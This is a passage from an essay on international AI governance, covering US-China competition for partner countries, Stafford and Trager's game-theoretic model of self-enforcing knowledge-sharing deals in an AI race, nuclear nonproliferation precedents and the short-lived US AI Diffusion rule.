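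Many governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the G7 discussions as partner countries. Less than a month later, institutions from Brazil, India and Kenya signed up to the UN network that a Chinese centre had helped to organise.

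This matters because a supplier can demand only as much as its offer improves on the recipient's next best option. Suppose a country values access to the best American model at 100 and a free Chinese model at 80. The American offer then adds only 20. If the country would lose 30 by following the attached safety rules, it will take the free model instead. Without the free model, it would have accepted the rules.

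Open-weight models especially weaken the threat to withdraw access, because no supplier can take back a model that has been downloaded. Ordinary commerce weakens it too. In January 2025 OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and some conflict areas of Ukraine from ChatGPT, and Google excluded six member states from Gemini. A government that wanted to offer such access as a reward would first have to take it away from paying customers. Its own companies would lose sales, and a rival could supply those customers instead.

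The threat still has some force, because even a free model needs chips and electricity to run. The Advisory Body found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, so a supplier of computing power may have more influence than a supplier of models. American chip export rules rest on a similar idea.

Access to the best models may also be worth a lot for certain purposes. A slightly older model will do for translation or farming advice, but a country defending itself against cyberattacks may need a model as good as the attacker's, and being a few months behind could leave it vulnerable. A research laboratory might pay a lot for a system that solves problems the free ones can't. The countries best placed to use such access tend to have skilled engineers and reliable infrastructure. It might therefore win concessions from South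 Korea or India, but it would probably do little to persuade a country whose main problem is an unreliable power supply.

Competition between suppliers would matter less if the United States and China set the same conditions on access. Both could require a few basic safety measures, such as reporting serious incidents, and still compete on price and quality. In 2026 the two countries reached what the NYU Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents, so some agreement is possible. A common condition on access would be much harder to negotiate, because each would have to turn away countries it was trying to win over. Such a condition also wouldn't affect anyone content with a model they had already downloaded.

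## Whether both sides would keep the bargain

No court can force a state to honour an AI treaty, so the bargain would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side would be worse off if it broke it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when a deal between two rival states would be self-enforcing. They find that this depends heavily on how far one state is ahead of the other.

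### A race with a deal on offer

In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, are pursuing transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the strategic position of whichever state reached it first. The leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, both states choose whether to do research, which lowers a state's payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Whichever state is ahead then decides how much of its knowledge to share. Nobody knows how many discoveries transformative AI will take, so any new discovery at the frontier might be the one that achieves it.

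States also benefit from ordinary discoveries. If both states have a piece of knowledge, each gains α/2 from it in every period. If only the leader has it, the leader gains α and the laggard gains nothing. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it gains τ in every later period and the other state loses κ.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to hand one over, or the laggard does any research, the sharing ends for good and the race resumes. The leader is certain to win under the deal, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing the research itself. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is trying new things.

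Stafford and Trager give an example with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth of a payoff next period, relative to the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Harm from an accident (λ) times its probability in a period of research (φ) | 0.25 |
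| α | Payoff per period from knowledge that only the leader has | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's gain per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |

With δ at 0.95, a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 20 in total. A discovery the laggard makes itself yields 0.45 a period, or about 9 in total. A 40% chance of such a discovery is worth much more than the research cost of 1 plus the expected accident cost of 0.25. The laggard will therefore keep racing however far behind it falls, and the leader can't wait for it to give up.

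The laggard breaks the deal when it is one discovery behind. Both states keep the deal when the gap is two discoveries, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more.

The laggard's decision depends on its chance of winning an open race. With these values, that chance is about 35% from one discovery behind, 24% from two and 17% from three. Winning rather than losing is worth τ + κ, or 5 a period, which is enough to make racing the better choice at 35%. At 24%, the laggard does better to save the cost of research and take the leader's discoveries for free.

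The leader's temptation is to withhold a discovery that it owes. Doing so leaves it with one more piece of knowledge to itself, which is worth an extra 0.45 a period, or about 9 in total. But it also starts a race, in which the laggard causes accidents and might win. The further ahead the leader is, the less it has to fear from that race, and at a gap of three the fear no longer deters it from withholding.

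Stafford and Trager then lower κ, which measures how bad losing is, from 4 to 1. Perhaps surprisingly, these lower stakes make the deal impossible at any gap. The laggard has less reason to race, so it would accept the deal however close it was to the leader. But the leader has less reason to avoid a race, so it withholds its discoveries whatever the gap.

The bargain also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. A state far enough behind will drop out of the race without a deal if they are worth little, but if they are worth too much, one state or the other will always prefer to race.

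Real pairs of countries are hard to place on this scale, because nobody can count the discoveries that separate, for example, the United States from China. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement might require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Both could work in principle, but the leader would have a strong incentive to argue about what counts as meeting the terms.

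In the model, the deal can hold even when cheating is hard to detect. In one extension, the laggard can research in secret, and the leader finds out only if there is an accident. The deal still holds in some cases, such as when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful, because the laggard then expects to lose more than it gains from secret research. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader instead shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This deal can also hold, but the leader may run out of discoveries to share after a run of bad luck, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or broke its promise.

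### Why knowledge may hold a deal together better than money

If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race but kept its knowledge to itself, the gap between them would grow and the laggard's threat to start racing again would weaken. Eventually the leader could stop paying without provoking a race. A laggard that saw this coming would start racing before then, and a leader that expected this would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, including the first, so the deal never starts. One large payment at the beginning would not solve the problem, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

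Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays constant. The laggard remains as able to resume the race as it was when it signed, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager also find, however, that payments work in some cases where sharing knowledge doesn't. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

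A footnote in their paper mentions letting the laggard use the technology through an API, without learning how it works, as another form of compensation. They don't model this, but their argument seems to imply that API access would work more like giving money than sharing knowledge. The laggard would learn less, the gap would widen, and the leader could cut off access once the threat had faded. If that inference is right, the leader's ability to revoke access makes it safer to give but harder for the laggard to trust. The inference would be weaker if the laggard could learn a lot from using the system, for instance by having it train local engineers.

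The model has only two players, while a real leader might face several laggards and have to satisfy all of them. The leader is never restrained. Under the deal, it is certain to reach transformative AI, and the breakthrough itself does no harm to the winner, so the model doesn't address the risk of a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control. It also excludes accidents caused by knowledge the leader shares, and so leaves out most of the dual-use objection. The payoffs cover only the two competitors, so a deal that suits both could still be bad for everyone else.

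### Did nuclear assistance buy restraint?

Stafford and Trager see the NPT as a real example of their bargain. The American and Soviet drafts at first only covered stopping the spread of weapons. Many other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the text, and the final version included promises about peaceful technology. On their account, those countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth persuading, but most were still far enough from one to accept the deal.

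Dane Swango, who studied the diplomatic documents, denies that the treaty was such a trade. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, quotes his conclusion that the negotiators did not share an understanding that states would receive assistance in exchange for restraint, and that the United States was unwilling to use fuel supplies to coerce states into joining. The drafting history gives him some support. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, governments proposed specific requirements that would have obliged owners of nuclear technology to share it, and the negotiators rejected them.

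O'Mahoney's own evidence comes mostly from a few years later. In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to pressure other countries to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, and Canada and the United States changed their policies. Canada made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea explicitly conditional on ratification. American officials led Italy and Japan to believe that their continued access to nuclear fuel and technology depended on it. South Korea and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. O'Mahoney grants that these governments had other considerations too, but calls the pressure crucial.

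Swango and O'Mahoney can both be largely right. The negotiators of the 1960s may not have agreed on a trade, and the suppliers may have created one after 1974 by enforcing it. If so, the threat to cut off supplies that these countries already relied on is what worked, and that is rather different from offering something new. Gibbons (2019) makes a similar but broader argument in *Supply to Deny*. After India's test, most major suppliers made assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and Gibbons's case studies of national decisions suggest that this was effective.

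But a state can join a treaty and still build weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested whether peaceful nuclear assistance makes that more likely, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier studies had left out. It also found a link between assistance and weapons programmes.

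These are correlations, and a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. Hymans (2011) even argues that civil cooperation may often hamper weapons work in developing countries. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that a civilian programme adds to a country's technical capacity, but also attracts outside scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

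Fuhrmann's results are also less damaging to the bargain than they first appear because, as Stafford and Trager point out, the same study found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Assistance might therefore raise the risk while the accompanying promise of restraint lowers it, and the net effect could be in either direction. A bigger problem for the bargain is a further finding, disputed by O'Mahoney, that NPT members were on average no more likely than other states to receive peaceful technology, and may have been less likely to sign a cooperation agreement. If that is correct, suppliers often provided the technology without requiring restraint in return.

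Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. That is an impressive record for the nonproliferation system as a whole, but alliances and the threat of sanctions also contributed, and nobody knows how much of it is due to assistance.

### When the supplier breaks the deal

Recipients of nuclear assistance have also complained about broken promises. Gregory describes how Egyptian officials came to regard suppliers' export restrictions as a discriminatory breach of Article IV, and how Egypt's foreign minister raised the matter at the treaty's 1985 review conference. The suppliers could reply that the article sets no amounts. When a promise is vague, the recipient can feel cheated while the supplier sincerely believes it has complied.

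The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was much more exact, and it still broke down. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, arguing among other things that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles, and reimposed its sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, but it reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified.

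Iran had kept the ability to expand its programme again. In Stafford and Trager's model, that kind of threat should hold the stronger side to a deal, but it didn't hold the United States to this one. One reason may be that the model treats each state as a single player whose aims never change. The American president who took office in 2017 valued the deal differently from his predecessor.

Getting the strongest states to restrain themselves is harder still. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case in which major powers held back from developing a powerful military technology unless a substitute was readily available. It also notes that the great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out elsewhere. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party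 to the treaty banning them, which makes that treaty a poor counterexample.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see a strong precedent for only one kind of multilateral arrangement for powerful military technologies, a nonproliferation regime combined with norms about how states may use them. They warn that it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons, because ordinary people use AI on everyday devices, whereas uranium is handled by specialists. The precedent fits a bargain in which the leading countries share something and all others hold back. It gives little reason to hope that the United States or China would stop building advanced AI in exchange for access to someone else's.

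### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States briefly offered computing power to most of the world on published terms. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country faced a basic cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

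A country could double its cap by signing an agreement that brought its export controls and technology security into line with America's. A company based in one of the capped countries could buy even more, up to about 320,000 chips over two years, if it met American standards for guarding its data centres and preventing chips from being diverted. These terms specified how much access each commitment would earn, which the treaty drafts do not. But the commitments concerned security, and no country had to test its own models or limit what it built.

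The offer lasted four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

The US government has since relied more on separate deals such as the Emirati one, which it announced in the same week. G42's planned share of the chips for one year is twice the basic cap that the rule had set for the whole country through 2027. An executive order in July 2025 also set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications.

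A separate deal lets the supplier ask for whatever it most wants from a particular country, such as distance from Huawei. But other governments can't look up what a given commitment would earn them, which makes it much harder to plan. Relying on published terms was not much safer in this case. A government that began rewriting its export controls in January 2025 to earn a larger quota could no longer have received one by mid-May, because the quotas were gone.
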